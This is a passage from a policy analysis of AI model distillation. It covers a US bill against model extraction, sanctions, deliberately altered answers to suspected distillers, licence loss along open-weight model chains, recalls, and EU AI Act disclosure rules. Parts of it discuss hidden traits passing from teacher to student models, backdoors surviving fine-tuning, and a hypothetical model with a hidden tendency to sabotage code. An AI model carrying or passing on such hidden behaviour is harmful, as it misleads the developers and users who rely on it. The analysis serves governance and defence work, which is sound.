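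The companies' shares were far from equal. An equal division would give each 50–133 billion tokens, or roughly 8–21 times the R1 dataset, but DeepSeek made fewer than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, that is about 1.4–3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's share comes to 120–325 billion. Anthropic's figures therefore suggest that distillation may have contributed a lot to MiniMax's models and much less to those of DeepSeek, the best-known of the three. But the figures cover only the campaigns Anthropic detected, and a small set of well-chosen answers can be more useful than a large, carelessly chosen one. Reuters describes a Chinese university team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

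Measuring distillation's effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. As CNAS acknowledges, outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a decision to devote scarce computing power to useful skills could produce that pattern. The public evidence supports the claim that distillation helps Chinese developers, but not that it is the main reason they have caught up. If it is only one of several factors, stopping it would slow them less than supporters of new sanctions expect.

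### A bill against model extraction

The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which two Republicans introduced in the House on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

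As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source American model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The querying must also circumvent access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit training on outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the requests.

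The last condition could cover V, even though V used its own account and its real name. The bill's sanctions do not apply to V if it is an American company, but they could if it is German, because the bill's definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they are. B sent no queries, so buying a finished file would probably not make it an attacker. Commissioning the file might, since the bill also covers those who "directed" an attack.

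Buyers of transfer-station logs seem to fall outside the definition because the programmers who wrote the prompts wanted working code and had no plan to train a model. The bill covers station operators as providers of fraudulent accounts, but not the people who buy their logs. Martindale calls buying other people's conversations an elusive route that is harder to stop than direct attacks, and the bill as introduced would leave much of that route open.

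The State Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify attackers and account providers. It would then publish the attackers' names on a website for up to five years. Within another 30 days, a committee of officials would have to vote on whether to add companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The President could also freeze their American assets. But the compulsory vote would cover only attacks that took place after the department finished this assessment, and the public list would cover only attacks from the past year. DeepSeek's alleged campaign of 2024–25 would be too old for either, although the President could still impose sanctions for it.

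FDD Action (2026), a foreign-policy lobby group, endorses the bill and says it closes a loophole in controls on chip exports. Hansen argues the bill would give the United States time to develop AI safely. Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants several amendments. Her main objection is to basing federal sanctions on private terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. Suppose a small French company trains a private model to sort complaints. OpenAI's business agreement expressly allows this use of outputs, while Google's general terms forbid it. The same work could count as an extraction attack with one supplier and as legitimate training with another. Maldonado would limit the offence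 to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would protect the French company but also exempt a vendor that openly breaks a ban under its own name.

She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it lists, and to protect academic research and security testing. The DeepSeek dates show why the evidence matters. The bill as introduced has no procedure for challenging an entry on the attackers list. It also bars the State Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission, so a listed company might never see the records used to list it.

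### Blacklists and procurement bans

The government could add companies to the Entity List now, without a new law. American suppliers would then need a licence to export controlled goods and technology, such as advanced chips, to those companies. This would make training more expensive for them, but would not alone prevent an American developer from downloading their open-weight models. Sanctions that freeze assets go further, since they can stop payments, hosting and licensing deals. Just Security supports escalating from Entity List restrictions to sanctions. It acknowledges that sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends transition periods and general licences.

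Many American firms build on Chinese open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent developers doing so even as American companies complain of distillation. In a report on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this reliance a security risk and proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They warned that removing the models later would take years. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, so a ban would raise costs for federal contractors.

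The proposed ban is based on a model's country of origin, which is a poor test for distillation. It would exclude a Chinese model whose developer had never used an American model as a teacher, but would allow an American model trained on dialogues from a vendor that had broken Anthropic's terms.

### Sharing warnings between developers

A distiller can divide its requests between OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together against distillation. They could exchange the addresses, payment details and prompt patterns of suspicious accounts. In an April memorandum, the White House promised to help developers coordinate and to share what the government knows.

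Competition law makes company lawyers cautious about sharing warnings with rivals. Just Security argues that narrow exchanges of security information would probably survive a legal challenge, and asks the competition authorities to confirm this, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. Cloud contracts are another obstacle. According to CNAS, Amazon promises customers that it will not share their inputs or the models' outputs with the models' developers, so Anthropic may never see suspicious requests that reach Claude through Amazon.

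Shared warnings could also harm an honest vendor. If one developer wrongly flags V and the others act on the warning, V could lose every supplier at once. Any scheme therefore needs a way for V to learn of the accusation and correct it.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes one sponsor who fears that rivals can stay close behind American companies for 5–10% of the spending. The other sponsor argues that each month rivals are delayed gives the United States time to build safeguards.

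### Deliberately altered answers

The agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less from them. A developer could give such customers less detailed explanations, weaker answers or occasional mistakes. According to the advisory, distillers run quality checks to detect countermeasures. An alteration therefore has to be hard to notice, which makes it dangerous to anyone who acquires the data later.

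V could receive altered answers even though it is not the kind of customer the agencies have in mind. According to Anthropic, the signs of a distillation attack include a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. V's 50,000 requests for customer-service dialogues, all from one template, show all these signs. Transfer stations add to the problem because they mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A programmer who only wants help with a bug may get deliberately faulty code, and the station may then sell that code in its logs.

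Suppose A suspects V and puts a small mistake, such as a wrong deadline for refunds, into 2% of its answers to V. V's file then contains 1,000 faulty dialogues. If B reads 100 dialogues at random, there is a 13% chance that none is faulty. Even if some are, B has to recognise that a plausible deadline is wrong. V's promise that A's model wrote every dialogue is still true, as are its statements about the account and the prompts, so B has no claim under them. B also has no contract with A. Unless V also warranted that the dialogues were accurate, B will probably bear the loss.

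The alteration might also pass on a trait to B's model. If A produces the weaker answers with a hidden system prompt, such as one telling the model to be careless, B's model could pick up the tendency even from answers that contain no mistakes. This is an inference from the experiments with owl-loving teachers, not a measured effect of any defence now in use. A distiller that discovers the alteration also has a reason to sell the file cheaply to a buyer with weaker tests.

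Developers can refuse a request, suspend an account or withhold the model's detailed reasoning, all of which are safer than secretly giving worse answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators trying to extract withheld reasoning from July onwards. Withholding can fail, but it does not put errors into anyone's dataset. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90–99%. That figure measures quantity, so it is not evidence that secretly worse answers are necessary or effective.

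A developer that alters answers should keep a record of them and let later holders of a file ask whether the file contains any. Distillers could use this service to remove the altered answers from their data, so the developer would have to limit it to buyers whose identity it has checked.

### Models distilled from distilled models

None of these measures defines a distilled model. H.R. 8283 defines an attack on a closed-source model, and the AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing of open models. Blacklists and sanctions apply to companies, while the procurement proposal applies to models of Chinese origin.

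The gap matters most when developers distil a model that was itself distilled from another. In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If R1 was itself distilled from GPT-4o, these models were distilled from a distilled model. DeepSeek permits anyone else to do the same. H.R. 8283 as introduced would not count distilling R1 as an attack, because R1 is an open-weight model, its owner is not American, and the owner has given permission. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from its models. Just Security cites research suggesting that such abilities already spread through open-weight releases in ways that controls on individual companies cannot easily reach.

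If Congress defined a distilled model as one trained on a protected model's outputs, directly or through any number of intermediate models, almost every new model would qualify, because the public web now contains a great deal of text generated by American models. A workable definition would need either a minimum amount of such data or a requirement that the developer knew its source. C, which adapted B's open-weight model without hearing of V or A, could not apply either test unless B had passed on a record of its training data.

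## Licences and records in chains of open-weight models

C finds B's model on Hugging Face. The page shows a licence, a description called a model card and, if the uploader filled in the field, a link to the model that B's was built from. This may be all the information C has before building on the weights. A licence can carry over much more easily with copied parameters than with copied behaviour, and the link records only copied parameters.

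### What a derivative copies

After fine-tuning a model, a developer can publish the full set of adjusted weights or, if it used LoRA, only the small correction. That correction is called an adapter, and users combine it with their own copy of the original model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, in the simplest case by averaging them:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda) W_2$$

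With λ = 0.5, weights of 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.6. Quantisation rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits and the model fits on a smaller computer. In all these cases, the new weights come directly from the old ones. In distillation, by contrast, the student learns from the teacher's outputs and does not need its weights.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, illustrates both kinds of copying. According to Verdict, Meta first trained it to copy the behaviour of a larger model, Muse Spark, by matching that model's raw output scores. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes quantised versions that Meta also published, which copy Muse Glimmer's parameters. The model would take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Verdict mentions a 17-gigabyte configuration, or about 4.5 bits per weight.

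A model can descend from one model through its weights and from another through its training data. DeepSeek built its small R1 models by starting with Qwen or Llama weights and training them to imitate R1's answers. If B fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on V's dialogues, its model would likewise be built on Qwen's weights and have some of the habits of A's model.

Derivatives make up a large share of the open-weight models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models whose developers continued the original training for 16%, and quantised models for 4%. In 7% of downloads, the model was at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

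### Whether a licence can follow the copy

Open-source licences are mainly copyright licences. The owner lets everyone copy the work on certain conditions, and anyone who copies it without meeting them infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence. If copyright protects weights, a licence could therefore still apply to them as they pass from B to C and on to whoever adapts C's model. It could not apply to a distilled student, which contains none of the teacher's weights. Adapters are harder to classify, because an adapter file contains none of the original weights but is useless without them.

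However, copyright may not protect weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that there is no settled precedent and that weights, like generated text, are unlikely to qualify. The conditions would then bind people only as a contract. A developer who ticks a box before downloading accepts that contract, but C may get the same weights from someone else's copy without being asked to accept it.

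The difference between copying parameters and copying behaviour therefore matters most if courts recognise copyright in weights. If they don't, even an owner whose weights were copied directly needs C's agreement, and is not much better off than A is against B.

### What current licences say about outputs

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially. Both require anyone who redistributes the model to keep the copyright and licence notices, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed. Neither restricts the use of outputs, so a vendor can sell training data written by such a model without breaking the licence. Alibaba releases most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Its usage policy forbids certain uses, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy. They also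 argue that such restrictions are incompatible with Apache's broad permissions.

Meta (2023) released Llama 2 on condition that nobody use its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives. The exception covered teachers and students that share a base model, the pairs in which the teacher is most likely to pass on traits to the student. The Llama 3 licence kept the ban. Since Llama 3.1 (July 2024), developers may train other models on the outputs, but any such model they release must have a name beginning with "Llama". Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (April 2025) keeps this rule.

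Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, someone who releases a product built on Llama's weights must supply the licence and display "Built with Llama". Someone who only trained a model on Llama's outputs doesn't have to do either, because the model may contain no part of Llama. They must still follow the naming rule, which is the only rule among these licences that puts the teacher's name where every user will see it. The naming rule probably works for only one generation, because if C trains a new model on the outputs of B's "Llama Service", C has used B's outputs and not Meta's.

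Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, apply to its earlier Gemma models. They count a model as a derivative if its developer trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it "perform similarly to Gemma". Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the terms and impose Google's use restrictions on the next recipient. The outputs are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them.

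A vendor in the middle can defeat both Meta's and Google's rules. Suppose V generates the dialogues with Gemma 3 and sells them to B. V has distributed only outputs, so it has no duty to pass on the terms. B's model might count as a derivative, although B wanted good customer service and may not have cared whether the model resembled Gemma. Under Google's terms, using a derivative counts as accepting them, but a court is unlikely to find that B agreed to terms it had never seen by running a model it had trained itself. Meta's naming rule has the same weakness. If V had used Llama instead, V would have accepted the licence, but B would name the model.

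Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is the MIT licence with one added condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The condition covers products that use the model or a derivative work, but does not mention outputs. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a separate licence, so developers can't assume that K2's terms apply to it.

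NVIDIA's Open Model License, as first published in June 2024, lets users create and distribute derivative models and claims no ownership of outputs. The terms that apply to a particular model can be harder to work out. NVIDIA offers one Google model under this licence and lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and Gemma's prohibited-use policy as additional information. A vendor could not easily tell from that list whether Google's rule on distilled student models applies.

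| Licence | Training other models on outputs | Distributing models that contain the weights |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | No restriction | Keep the notice |
| Apache 2.0 (most Qwen models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer) | No restriction | Pass on the licence, keep notices, mark changed files |
| Llama 2 | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives | Pass on the licence and notice |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Allowed if the new model's name starts with "Llama" | Pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama" |
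| Gemma terms (earlier Gemma models) | Allowed, but a student meant to perform like Gemma is a derivative | Pass on the terms and use restrictions |
| Kimi K2 | No restriction | Keep the notice; very large products display "Kimi K2" |

Meta and Google have recently moved to the simpler licences. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, and Meta's Muse Glimmer has the same licence, according to Hugging Face's *muse glimmer* (2026). Vendors benefit because they can sell outputs from these models openly. But a developer who trains on Muse Glimmer's outputs doesn't have to say so, whereas one who trains on Llama 4's must put "Llama" in the new model's name.

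### How much of a licence survives

C can learn from a licence only if each developer in the chain passes it on. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each model to its declared parents. Some families spanned nearly 40 generations. The licence changed in about 48,000 (14.98%) of 320,065 parent-child links.

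Most licence changes went in the same direction. The researchers ranked 20 common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one, and 84% did. Seven of the top eight licences were commercial or otherwise restrictive, including Gemma's and several of Llama's. Some changes are harmless, such as a developer adding Apache terms to work based on an MIT-licensed model. A change from Gemma's terms to MIT is more serious, because the next user is no longer told that Google restricts use of the model.

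Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, applied automatic rules to 908,449 related models on the hub and flagged 55.46% of them. The most common problem by far was a missing or inconsistent licence label, which affected 50.6% of the models, so the total overstates how serious the problems were. Another 13.2% no longer carried restrictive terms that applied to an ancestor model. The problems varied with how developers had made the derivative.

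| Derivative | Parents with no licence | Children with no licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuned model | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merged model | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Quantised model | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have spent money and private data on fine-tuning believe they have made an independent model and can license it as they like. Uploaders of adapters may assume that the original model's licence is enough, since users have to download that model anyway. Merging makes the ancestry especially hard to follow. One merged Llama model lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, including one whose licence forbids commercial use.

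Licences disappear even more often when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found calls to popular Hugging Face models in 136,375 public software projects. They compared each model's licence with that of the project using it, and classed 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and projects as violations.

This figure probably overstates how many developers broke a licence. In 85% of the violations, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's. But code that calls a model by name usually downloads the weights when someone runs it, so the project doesn't distribute them. The Llama terms once covered any product that "uses" the model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, by the lawyer Mitchell (2024), shows that Meta changed this to "contains" in version 3.1.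 If none of the cases in that 85% is a violation, the rate falls to 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues' own rate under the European Commission's licence-compatibility rules was 3.2%.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, and share-alike licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, in 4.7%. AI-specific licences survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the 2025 study, but the two studies used different samples and measures, so this is not evidence that practice improved.

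The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label and appears in 1,656 applications. Of the 21 training datasets it declares, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms, which users cannot learn from the label alone. The label may be legally wrong if a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, but courts have not settled that question.

The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked. Clarifying the rights in those datasets would therefore fix more chains than asking every small developer to investigate. Even a correct label may not be enough to comply with a licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an earlier audit by Jewitt and colleagues, found that over 96% of permissively labelled datasets and models lacked the full licence text their licences require.

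### What the hub records about C's model

C fills in a short block of metadata when it publishes its model. The relevant lines might read:

```
license: apache-2.0
base_model: company-b/service-model
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The base-model field creates the link to B's page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relationships the field can express: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version. If C leaves out the relationship, the hub tries to infer it. All four relationships involve a model's parameters, and the documentation describes no field for a teacher model. DeepSeek could use the field to link its small R1 models to Qwen or Llama, but none of the four relationships describes their connection to R1, their teacher.

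A separate field lists training datasets, but it is meant for datasets on the hub, and V sold its dialogues privately. Even if V had posted them, B might not have listed them. Jewitt and colleagues report that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have any training datasets declared in their metadata. C's page therefore leads to B but not to A or V, even if C copied every available field correctly.

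Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem". They examined the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models supplied training data or feedback. Users then can't tell, for example, whether a model's way of refusing requests came from its developer or from a teacher model. C would also need the teacher's name to judge the risk of subliminal transfer, because C has to compare two base models and B's base-model field lists only one.

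B could name A's model in the text of its card, but the cards of later models would probably leave this out. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. Developers also leave out facts they know. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a Central Kurdish speech release that inherits non-commercial terms from the weights it started from, but omits them from both its model card and its dataset card.

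Chae and colleagues propose a standard card that lists upstream models, sources of synthetic data and distillation relationships. They also suggest that hubs carry this information forward automatically whenever someone fine-tunes or republishes a model. A teacher field that C's page inherited from B's would solve the problem in the example, provided B filled it in correctly. But B might not know that V's reseller had switched models, and if A's terms forbid training on outputs, B has a reason to leave the field empty. A hub could at least require B to name the teacher, state that there was none or state that it doesn't know, so that readers don't take an empty field to mean there was no teacher.

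Like the hub's own records, the family-tree studies cannot show how many models on the hub were distilled from an undisclosed teacher model. Laufer and colleagues count only relationships that uploaders declared, and Han and colleagues leave distillation for future work.

### Correcting a model after release

Suppose customers discover that C's model favours one courier company, and C traces the preference to B's weights. A can't change B's model, and V may not know that C exists. B can train and publish a corrected version, but that won't change existing copies.

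If B chose MIT or Apache 2.0, it also has no right to make anyone stop using the old version. The Gemma terms do require users to delete all copies and derivatives when Google terminates the agreement, but Google may terminate only if the user has broken it, and an inherited trait is not a breach. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, under which the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, comes closest to imposing a recall duty, because it requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a developer generally can't see who runs downloaded weights. Meta acknowledges that it has no access to the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models.

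C could switch to B's corrected weights and repeat its own fine-tuning. A cheaper method would be to add B's correction to C's existing weights:

$$W_C^{\text{new}} = W_C + (W_B^{\text{new}} - W_B)$$

If a weight was 0.50 in B's old model, 0.47 in the corrected one and 0.52 in C's, C would change it to 0.49. This keeps C's adjustment of 0.02, but it may not remove the trait, since C's fine-tuning could have changed how the weights work together. C would have to test the result. The method needs B's old weights, so B should keep them available to developers repairing a derivative. It does not help someone who trained a model of a different shape on C's outputs.

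Waiting for later fine-tuning to remove the trait would be risky. *BadNets*, an earlier security study that Han and colleagues cite, found that backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) stayed effective after others adapted the model. A subliminal trait may be less durable, but C has no good reason to assume so. A quantised copy is even more likely to keep the trait, because its maker tries to change the model's behaviour as little as possible.

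Hubs have more practical power than B. They can remove a model, hide it from search or restrict access, as Chae and colleagues recommend for models repeatedly linked to misuse. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also describes a field that adds a banner to an old model's page, linking to its replacement. The banner helps people who visit the page, but a company that downloaded the weights a year ago has little reason to go back to it.

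A hub could use its family trees to warn the developers of derivatives directly. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model. The developers of the other 128 built on someone else's version and might never look at IBM's page, but the hub could follow the links and notify them too. It would miss derivatives whose uploaders left the base-model field empty, private copies, and student models trained on the outputs of any model in the family.

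Removing a file has even less effect on models already trained on it. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that had circulated labelled as MIT-licensed. Developers had already trained models on it, including LLaMA and BloombergGPT, and the withdrawal did not change those models' weights.

Deleting B's page would break C's link to it and might leave investigators without the weights they need for comparison. The hub should normally keep the page and its history, replace the download button with a warning, and give the old weights only to people who need them for repair or research. If B has a dangerous trait, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code, the hub should also block derivatives that still have it.

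B can prepare for a recall before it releases the model. Hugging Face lets developers require users to share their contact details before downloading, which would give B a list of people to warn. The list would include C, which downloaded the weights from B's own page, but not anyone who got them from a re-uploaded copy.

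## Laws that require disclosure of synthetic training data

Hugging Face lets B choose whether to mention A's model, but EU law may require B to name it. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. They must use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, which has a section for naming the models that generated any synthetic data. Whether B has to name A's model depends on how B bought the dialogues and how much computing power it used for training. California and China also regulate training data, but neither requires developers to tell the public which model generated their synthetic data.

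### The same dialogues under different headings

Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had someone create on its behalf, to train its model on another model's outputs. The provider names each general-purpose model on the market that generated the data and links to that model's own summary. If B orders 50,000 dialogues from V and V generates them with A's model, V has created them on B's behalf, so B has to name A's model.

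Now suppose V already had the same 50,000 dialogues, word for word, in its catalogue. V created them for itself, so B reports them in section 2.2.2, which covers private datasets from third parties. B gives only a general description there, such as English text generated by AI, and names the dataset only if its name is publicly known. No field in that section requires the teacher's name.

B might disclose even less under section 2.2.1, which covers data licensed by rightsholders and requires the provider to state only that it has such licences and which kinds of content they cover. B should not use this section, because V probably has no copyright in the dialogues. But if a vendor claimed copyright in its selection of dialogues, B would have an argument for using it.

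Providers list free public datasets in section 2.1, even if they are synthetic. They must name and link to a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that kind used for training. If B trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. A file of 50,000 dialogues with 500 tokens each has only 25 million, so B would not have to name it. Yet Feng and colleagues gave a student model a strong preference for cats with only 25,800 number lists, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to whether it can pass on a trait.

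| How B got the dialogues | Section | What B must publish about them |
|---|---|---|
| Generated them itself or ordered them from V | 2.5 | The name of A's model and a link to its summary |
| Bought them ready-made | 2.2.2 | A general description |
| Licensed them from a rightsholder | 2.2.1 | That it has such licences, and for which kinds of content |
| Downloaded them free, above the 3% threshold | 2.1 | The dataset's name and a link |
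| Downloaded them free, below the threshold | 2.1 | A general description |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) justifies the sparse entries for private data as a way to protect trade secrets. It also lists as a benefit of the summaries that companies may learn whether others have used their models for distillation. In a ready-made sale, A cannot learn this from B's summary, which will contain nothing about A's model, even though A has the strongest interest in knowing and took no part in the sale.

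The Commission foresaw that the simplest way around section 2.5 would be to hire someone else to generate the data, so commissioned data belongs in that section and not in 2.2.2. But the line between commissioned and ready-made data is easy to blur. For example, B might mention to V that it would buy dialogues about late parcels if V had any, and V might add some to its catalogue a month later. B never placed an order, so it could argue that V did not act on its behalf.

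Section 2.5 also covers AI feedback, where a student model is trained on another model's judgments. This is sensible, since Kim and Choi found that a judge's scores can pass its traits to the student. However, the section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". If V had A's model reword 50,000 real conversations, B might call that cleaning and leave A's model out of its disclosure. Gisler and colleagues transferred a liking for dolphins through this kind of faithful paraphrase.

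A provider that used a teacher model that isn't on the market, such as a large internal one, must disclose information about it. This includes a general description of the model's training data, if that is known and others need it to exercise their rights. Without this rule, a developer could train a private model on data it did not want to list, have that model write new text, and report only the new text.

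### Who has to publish a summary

The duty applies only to providers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token. If B trained a model with 3 billion parameters from scratch on 5 trillion tokens, it would use about 9 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. With 10 trillion tokens, it would exceed the threshold.

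A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Suppose B fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on roughly 18 trillion tokens, so the original training took about

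$$6 \times (7.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 8.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, and a third of that is 2.7 × 10²³. If B goes through V's 25 million tokens three times, it uses about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 80,000 times less than the threshold. The Act also counts the generation of synthetic data towards training compute. Even if A's model had a trillion parameters, writing the dialogues would add only about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and B would still be thousands of times below the threshold.

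B and C would therefore not have to publish summaries. The merged Llama model with 19 ancestors would also be exempt, because merging takes almost no compute. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, which is a reasonable aim. But it also exempts the step at which hidden traits are known to enter a model, since most of the experiments in which students acquired such traits used fine-tuning on about this scale.

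A modifier that does cross the threshold reports only the data it used for the modification. In a field called "model dependencies", it also names the version of the model it started from and links to that model's summary. From this field and section 2.5, C would learn the names of both the base model and the teacher, which it needs to judge the risk of subliminal transfer. For its small R1 models, for example, DeepSeek would list Qwen or Llama as the base model and R1 as the teacher, although the fine-tuning was almost certainly too small to trigger the duty.

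### Fuller records that C cannot demand

Providers must also keep a longer technical file and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, the file must describe the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it. Annex XII sets out a shorter version for downstream firms that build the model into their own products. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others, combines the two in one form. Providers use the form to describe the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data, but that entry is for regulators, and downstream firms receive only the broad kinds of data source.

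Regulators must keep such files confidential, so trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to giving them the files than to publishing a summary. The AI Office could learn A's name from B's file even when B's summary leaves it out, but it would have to ask for the file, and it has no duty to tell C.

C may not be entitled even to the shorter version, because the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from both annexes unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer can't find a teacher's name by inspecting the weights, although the argument for the exemption is that anyone can inspect an open model. The European Commission points out that these providers must still publish the public summary, so for an open model it may be the only document C can get.

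### Deadlines and fines

The AI Office has been able to enforce the summary duty since 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and may leave gaps in their summaries if they explain why they can't fill them. A provider that keeps training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

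An amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not delay the requirements described above. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists no change to Article 53 and reports wider supervisory powers for the AI Office. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL (2026) warned its members not to read the amendment as a general slowdown in enforcement.

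The AI Office does not check whether a provider used particular content. It can easily see that B left section 2.5 empty, but is much less likely to find out that B filed commissioned dialogues under 2.2.2.

### What providers have published

Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled one. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The paper scores the five documents on 242 criteria for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether a reader can act on it). The table gives the combined scores for synthetic data and "other" sources.

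| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct (SpeakLeash) | 100% | 100% |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 100% | Not applicable |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 100% | Not applicable |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 8.89% | 0% |

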